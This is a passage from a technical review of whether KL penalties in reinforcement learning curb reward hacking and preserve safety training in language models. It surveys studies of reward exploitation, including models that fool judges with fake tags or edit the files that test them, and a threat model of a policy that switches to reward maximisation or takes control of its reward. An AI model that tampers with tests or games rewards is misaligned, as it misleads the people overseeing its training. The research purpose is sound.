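| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the models learned to confuse the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's answers were almost never correct by the end. The KL penalty prevented that collapse, and the larger model scored 18 points higher than before training. This is strong evidence that a penalty can limit exploitation, although the larger model's result comes from a single run. With the rule-based reward, the smaller model scored 8 points lower with the same penalty than without it, while the larger model's score barely changed.

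Gradient regularisation did better in every column, but the comparison is not quite fair to the penalty. The researchers took both β and γ from their earlier experiments without tuning them for these tasks, but tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and report only one for the penalty. When they tuned both methods on a task with learned preferences, the gap was smaller for two of three model sizes (18.5% to 16.9% and 29.2% to 27.6%). For the largest, it was 59.2% to 52.8%.

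The experiment gives no reason to expect the same protection from the much weaker penalties used in reasoning recipes. Its correctness reward ran from 0 to 2, so its β of 0.05 is equivalent to 0.025 on a 0/1 scale. That is 25 times the coefficient in *DeepSeek-R1* and 250 times the one NVIDIA used. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation has a risk too, since it may favour a wrong behaviour that earns a high reward over a broad, flat region.

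### Experiments with a known exploit

Li and colleagues varied β in a setting small enough to measure exploitation exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the checker accepted each problem's correct answer and one designated wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered correctly 44% of the time, and the designated wrong answer made up an average of 12.8% of accepted outputs per prompt.

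Without a KL penalty, the result depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, its share fell to 2.5%. All the problems use the same model parameters, so training on problems that rejected the answer also made it less likely on the one that accepted it. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, none had this effect, and the answer's share averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. With sampled GRPO and groups of eight, the share rose by 66 percentage points.

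In the case where training had suppressed the exploits, adding the penalty and raising β to 0.3 returned them to exactly their share under the original model, as the theory predicts. True accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the model toward a reference model that was worse than what training would have reached without the penalty. About two-thirds of the drop probably comes from the restored exploits, and the rest from ordinary wrong answers that such a strong penalty also brings back.

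The sweep provides less evidence about the opposite case, because it used a learning rate at which the universal exploit grew only slightly on average. At three times that rate, without a penalty, the exploit's share rose by 60 percentage points, so a pull toward the original 12.8% should have helped a great deal. The model is also tiny, and the researchers planted the exploits in its training data.

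*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a realistic reference model can come to contain an exploit. A model had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, but it could also edit the file that tested the answer. Only two of eight models learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were exploits that filtering had missed because they passed the tests. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model exploited the tests in over 96% of its answers.

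The experiment did not vary β, but the KL penalty for this change is easy to estimate. Raising the exploit rate from 1.2% to 96% takes about 4.1 nats of KL divergence, compared with 13.1 if the rate had started at one in a million, so contamination reduces the divergence by more than two-thirds. At β = 0.001, though, the penalty is trivial in both cases (0.004 and 0.013 of reward).

Removing the exploits from the fine-tuning data was the most effective remedy. Exploitation then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any version. Removing them would also give a KL penalty a cleaner reference model to pull toward. Subtracting reward when the model tampered with a file also worked, and needed only a program that compares the files before and after.

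A stronger grader also reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against a stronger grader exploited their grader less than policies trained against a weak one did, but a panel of other graders continued to reject some of the points the stronger grader had newly awarded.

Saturation can hide this exploitation, because the logged reward is 1 whether the model does the task properly or exploits a flaw in the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks in which a program could check both the decision and the reasons for it. Rewards for the decision alone saturated within a few steps and left almost no training signal. In every replication, training with one lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training with the exact reward. Neither this paper nor the rubric study tests whether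 a KL penalty would have helped.

### Rewards with extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a small KL divergence can guarantee a good outcome when the reward is wrong. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The answer depends on how often the reference model's outputs have very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

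If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy provably achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. One such policy gives outputs with rewards above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t, for a fixed c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. As t rises, the policy produces these outputs less often, but they have higher rewards, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

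Suppose the reference model produces a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises the average reward by 10 by producing such outputs more often. With t = 1,000, the policy produces them 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. This policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so its true value is hardly any better despite the higher average reward. If the probability fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence would stay near 10 nats for both values of t, because the reference model would produce extreme outputs much more rarely.

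This result does not apply to a 0/1 reward, because an exploit used 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average reward. An almost unchanged policy therefore cannot have a much higher reward. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward avoids the problem. The result matters more for unbounded learned rewards, and for tasks such as trading, where capping the reward would distort the goal.

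The reward models tested looked mostly light-tailed. One of them was also searched for token sequences that it would overrate. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out sequences that the model overrates more.

For heavy-tailed rewards, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training will find them. A more reassuring theorem covers light-tailed errors. If these errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without bound as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors violate the independence assumption. Flawed outputs may earn high scores because of the same features that make them bad. This dependence would explain why Gao,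 Schulman and Hilton saw true reward decline even if their reward models were light-tailed.

### A reference model that only predicts people

Developers may trust the people whose text the reference model learned from, but the penalty measures distance from the model's predictions of what those people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make the penalty ineffective.

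Small KL divergences do not add up the way ordinary distances do. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but a predictor of their behavior gives it a probability of 0.5% because of remaining uncertainty. The divergence from the people to the predictor is only 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes takes the harmful action.

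The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. An ideal Bayesian predictor assigns some weight to every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen, and more to those that short programs can express. One such explanation is that people act normally until some new event happens and then do whatever maximises reward. Data from before the event cannot lower this explanation's weight relative to that of normal behaviour, because the two predict the same behaviour until then. If describing the switch takes 100 extra bits of program, the predictor gives the switch at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight it gives normal behaviour.

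A policy that makes this switch therefore has a total divergence of at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, no matter how long it then runs. At β = 0.001, the total penalty is at most about 0.07. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The argument makes the strong assumptions that the predictor is ideal, which no computer can achieve, that the agent is capable enough to find the strategy, and that near-maximal reward is dangerous. The last assumption often fails in a saturated run on mathematics problems, where honest answers already earn the maximum reward, so an exploit cannot earn more. It is more plausible for an agent that acts over a long period and could gain control of its own reward. Many reference models have also had instruction training, so they are not pure predictors, though R1-Zero's first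 reference model was close to one.

Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. However, they trained a language model with a KL penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. Mixtral tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

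They do not recommend replacing KL with another measure of distance. Total variation distance, for example, increases by about 0.01 when a behaviour's probability rises to 1%, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a billion, while KL increases more for the rarer one. They propose replacing the reference model with one that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what a trusted person would do. In theory, such a model avoids giving probability to actions merely because it cannot rule them out. The exact version takes too much computation to run, and they had no practical approximation to test.

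## Does the penalty preserve safety training and other earlier behaviour?

Some developers also keep the KL penalty to preserve what the model learned before reinforcement learning, such as general knowledge and the tendency to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. But the penalty measures distance only on outputs sampled for the training prompts, so in a run on mathematics problems it doesn't directly penalize changes in how the model responds to harmful requests.

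Suppose the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time, and mathematics training lowers this to 50%. On that prompt, the policy's KL from the reference model is 1.6 nats. But the prompt isn't in the training set, so the change affects neither the logged KL nor the penalty. Even if one training prompt in 1,000 were like this, the change would add only 0.0016 nats to the average KL. With β = 0.001, that would lower the objective by less than two millionths.

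The penalty can still affect refusals indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Keeping its mathematics answers near the reference model's may also keep its refusals near the reference model's. However, if the mathematics answers match the reference again, the penalty's gradient is zero whether or not the refusals have recovered. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a KL term computed on the current task does not guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge.

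Developers can apply the penalty directly to refusals by adding harmful requests to the training prompts. If a refusal earns a reward of 1 and the policy always refuses, the groups of responses to these prompts are saturated and only the penalty acts on them. The reward would correct the policy if it started complying, so the penalty matters mainly for things the reward doesn't check, such as how the model explains a refusal. This works only if the recipe keeps saturated groups in the batch, and dynamic sampling removes them.

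### The reference model as a safety decision

A penalty toward a safety-trained reference model pulls the policy toward that model's refusals. A raw pretrained model has learned only to predict text, so a penalty toward it favours whatever text that model would have produced, including a plausible answer to a harmful request. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves a related limit for a method that reweights a frozen reference. The amount of old behaviour the method can preserve depends on how much of that behaviour the reference contains. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, the penalty pulled the policy toward a poor reference.

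The behaviour the penalty preserves depends partly on when developers copy the model to make the reference. Many first fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then use the result as the reference for reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, the penalty preserves those weaker refusals.

This loss can be large. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 adversarial prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 9.9% of them. Two reasoning models fine-tuned from it, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 27.5% and 50.3%. A penalty toward s1.1-32B would therefore keep a policy close to a model that answers about half of these prompts harmfully.

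Using the earlier Instruct model as the reference would avoid this, but the penalty would also pull the model away from the reasoning style it learned in fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning from either fine-tuned model, so their results don't show which reference would work better. Resetting the reference after safety has declined can also preserve that decline.

### Forgetting without a penalty

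If the penalty preserves earlier behaviour, training with β = 0 should cause a measurable loss of that behaviour. If the penalty only adds noise, removing it should cause no such loss and should improve training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that GRPO without a KL penalty caused little loss of earlier abilities. They trained dozens of models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used either GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL term, or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for truthfulness, general knowledge and coding. As GRPO improved the new skill, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing earlier abilities, most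 sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model even without a penalty. It trains on outputs sampled from the policy, so it mostly reweights answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward text it would rarely write. On the chemistry task, they compared two methods that sampled from the policy with two that used fixed answers. The methods that sampled from the policy forgot less and had a smaller KL from the starting model. Training on wrong answers as well as correct ones made little difference.

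They then tested whether KL itself predicts forgetting, using a small image classifier that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. The loss of accuracy on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against the KL on the digit task, whichever training method they used (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). This was the KL from the original model to the trained one. KL in the opposite direction, which the penalty uses, predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93). The size of the change in the parameters was a much weaker predictor (R² = 0.34 to 0.58). In language models, KL predicted forgetting less well than in the classifier (R² = 0.71).

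The strongest evidence that KL matters comes from supervised training on labels chosen to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. This training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0/1 reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. For a model that can represent any distribution, this policy is the filtered reference, so adding a small KL penalty would not change the result. But the proof assumes that training is a series of exact projections. The plain gradient steps described earlier favour whichever correct method is already most common, so a real run can end further from the starting model than it would under that assumption.

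*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* explains the contrast with supervised fine-tuning using a model that divides its probability between an old behaviour, with share w, and a new one. If the two don't overlap, the loss from supervised training on new examples is

ln( 1/(1 − w) ) + a term that does not depend on w

The first term falls from 1.20 nats at w = 0.7 to 0.11 at w = 0.1, so training drives the old behaviour's share toward zero, no matter how well the model had learned it. Mixing in old examples prevents this. If they make up 20% of the data, the old behaviour keeps a 20% share.

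The paper treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as minimising the divergence from the policy to a target distribution that includes the old behaviour. If the old behaviour has a 0.7 share of the target, the part of the divergence that comes from mismatched shares is zero when the policy also gives it 0.7 and 0.79 nats when the policy gives it only 0.1, so minimising the divergence preserves the old behaviour.

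This result provides only limited evidence about safety. The paper assumes that the target contains the old behaviour, and the KL-penalised objective has such a target only when β is above zero. The two behaviours are also alternative answers to the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that training on mathematics leaves refusals to other prompts intact.

Later experiments suggest that KL is a less reliable guide to forgetting than *RL's Razor* implies. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, tasks and training methods. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on a number puzzle, its KL was 34.9 and it lost 0.9 points on other tasks. Fine-tuning the same model on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions gave a KL of only 3.0 but a loss of 14.0 points. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge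 with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger KL came with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation used only six data points.

Penalising KL may not reduce forgetting, even if KL predicts it. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, while stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring earlier abilities. The model was trained on fixed answers, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

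### Forgetting with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models using GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), keeping the starting models and data the same. The training task was instruction following, general knowledge or the number puzzle. Gains on the training task and losses on other tasks were similar with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

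In most of these settings, there was little forgetting for the penalty to prevent. With the penalty, the two larger models lost at most 0.2 points on other tasks in five of six cases. In the sixth, Llama trained on instruction following lost 3.4 points. So the penalty affected the trade-off in the setting where forgetting was most noticeable.

The experiment isolates the effect of the penalty well, but it provides little evidence about safety. Chen and colleagues compared only the average score across the five other tasks, two of which were safety tests, so a ten-point loss on one safety test would lower that average by just two points.

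In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a longer training sequence, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, on seven question-answering datasets one after another. At the end, average accuracy on the seven tasks was 60.0% with the penalty (β = 0.01) and 59.5% without it. They conclude that the penalty is not the main reason reinforcement learning causes little forgetting.

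Their tests of other abilities are less reassuring. MMMU and MMLU-Pro measure broad knowledge, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. Each row shows scores when the model reasoned first or answered directly.

| Test | Before training | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
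| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE, reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

Without the penalty, the POPE score with reasoning fell by 12.4 points. The score for direct answers rose by 5.4 points, so the model could still recognise the objects, but reasoning first led it to make more mistakes. This is the clearest loss of earlier behaviour at β = 0 in these studies, and it affects factual reliability as well as skill.

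The comparison may also understate the penalty's benefit. Training without the penalty was unstable on the last three datasets, and the researchers restarted from earlier checkpoints until it converged. The scores therefore leave out the failed attempts.

Other experiments varied β without testing zero. *Safety Instincts* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models safer, so the earlier behaviour at risk was general ability. At β = 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one. Raising β to 0.005 gave the best general scores in the sweep and lowered resistance only to 98.3%, but at β = 0.01 resistance fell to 93.6%.

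A penalty can also limit the damage when training on the reward makes the model worse. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model learned to move through a scene to a target viewpoint. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded 24.8% of the time. One form of GRPO lowered this to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01, so the stronger penalty preserved more of the original skill but not all of it.

Phan and colleagues instead recommend training on the abilities that developers want to keep. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning rewards, performance on a perception task fell by 7%. Their method, which mixes general data into training and gives less weight to objectives that have stopped improving, raised performance by about 2% over the starting model. Including the other abilities in the training objective addresses the KL penalty's main limitation, though these results don't isolate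 the penalty's effect.

### Penalising the loss of mastered answers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) argues that the usual penalty uses the wrong divergence for preserving earlier behaviour. That penalty, KL from policy to reference, can increase by only a limited amount when the policy stops giving some correct answers. KL from reference to policy weights outputs by the reference model's probability, and grows without limit as the policy's probability of an answer the reference would give approaches zero. The paper calls such divergences *mass-covering*.

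Their method treats mastered and hard prompts differently:

1. Before training, sample eight answers to each prompt from the starting model.
2. Classify the prompt as mastered if enough answers are correct (six of eight for Llama, seven of eight for Qwen).
3. On hard prompts, train with the reward and no divergence penalty.
4. On mastered prompts, drop the reward and apply only the divergence, using stored answers from the starting model.

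Only the penalty therefore acts on mastered prompts, as in a saturated GRPO group, but the stored answers come from the reference model instead of the policy. In the two-style example, even when the policy rarely samples the second style, half of the stored answers use it, so training regularly reinforces it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct on Bird, the dataset used for training, and on Spider, a different SQL dataset. The last column averages six mathematics tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

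| Method | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Usual KL direction, coefficient 0.01 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| KL from reference to policy, mastered prompts only | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

Training without a penalty caused clear forgetting here, unlike in *RL's Razor*. The difference may be partly due to what the tests measure. *RL's Razor* reports ordinary benchmark performance, while success within many attempts also depends on how varied a model's answers are.

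The usual penalty preserved some of this variety on the dataset used for training but none on Spider, and the mathematics average was lower than with no penalty. This is consistent with the penalty measuring distance only on the training prompts. But the extra loss in mathematics is uncertain, because 2.5 points of the 3.9-point gap come from five problems on two small competition tests. A drop from 41.8% to 33.8% on a larger set of olympiad problems is stronger evidence of a loss.

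The penalty's effect also varied by model. After training on mathematics, Llama's average on seven mathematics tests fell from 55.06 to 51.80 without a penalty and to 49.64 with the usual one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 65.39 to 67.71 without a penalty and to 68.01 with one.

Treating mastered prompts separately worked much better, but the direction of the divergence may not be the reason, because the method also changed which prompts had a penalty and where the answers came from. The researchers tried intermediate divergences within the same method, and even the one closest to the usual KL averaged 57.90 in mathematics, which suggests that rehearsing stored answers accounts for much of the improvement. GRPO's k3 loss also has the average gradient of a mass-covering divergence at each token, but it doesn't use stored answers.

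Rehearsal needed few prompts. A related version of the method counted a problem as mastered only if the model solved it in all eight attempts, and applied the divergence to 692 of 8,958 training problems. It scored 87.2 on Spider, compared with 80.6 for GRPO. Problems that give almost no reward gradient can therefore help preserve earlier behaviour.

### Safety scores after reasoning training

Cho and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on safety. They tested models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful requests. One automatic grader rated each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another classified it as harmful or not. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning solutions.

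The average hides a pattern that matters for safety-trained models. These are the results on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets:

| Starting model | Harmful answers before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% with GRPO, 38.0% with REINFORCE++ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% after mathematics, 14.9% after code |
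| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The least safe model improved, but the safest one got worse. Its increase of 5.8 points is nearly four standard errors if the two measurements are independent. It showed no consistent increase on the other four sets, but they contain only 40 to 178 prompts each. The overall average therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves safety training in the models that have it.

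The starting model still affected the rate of harmful answers more than the training did. After reinforcement learning, the models that began with Instruct training gave harmful answers 15% to 17% of the time, compared with 38% to 53% for those that began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This supports starting from a safety-trained model, but it doesn't show that the penalty preserved the safety training, because the models might have changed little without it.

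Cho and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models with β = 0.0001 and their 32-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001. They did not test β = 0 or vary β for the same model. The larger increase came with the larger coefficient, but also in the larger model, so these results can't isolate the penalty's effect. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning can't isolate it either, because both the data and the source of the answers change.

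They also offer a theoretical argument for why safety should survive. Starting from the closed-form optimum, they bound the change in the rate of safe outputs for a prompt by

| Cov( s, exp(g/β) ) | / E[ exp(g/β) ]

where g is the success rate of a type of answer, s is its safety rate, and the averages are over the reference model's outputs. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

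This result treats each prompt separately and assumes the penalty also applies to harmful requests. In mathematics training it doesn't, so any change in refusals comes through the shared parameters, which the theory leaves out. The paper's worst-case bound is also weak for hard prompts. When β is small and the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, the bound on the change in the safety rate is 200 percentage points, although no rate can change by more than 100. When the reference model succeeds 99% of the time, the bound is about 10 points.

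### Which behaviours need an anchor?

Short runs on text tasks mostly fit the view that the penalty isn't needed to preserve general knowledge and similar skills. Both *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found little forgetting without it (β = 0). The evidence that the penalty makes training worse is less consistent. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, removing the penalty slightly helped ordinary GRPO but lowered the average accuracy of the paper's own method by 0.8 points.

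The anchor view has more support in longer multimodal training. POPE scores fell at β = 0, and general performance was also worse without a penalty in the *APO* experiment described earlier. The evidence on variety is mixed, because the usual penalty preserved some variety on the training task but not on the other SQL dataset.

There is not yet enough evidence to decide between the two views for refusals, honesty under pressure and resistance to attacks. None of these studies reports separate safety scores when the same safety-trained model goes through reasoning training with β at zero and at several positive values. A useful comparison would also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

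After the reward saturates, the penalty pulls the policy's answers to the training prompts back toward the reference model, but none of these experiments measured whether the policy's refusals recover too.
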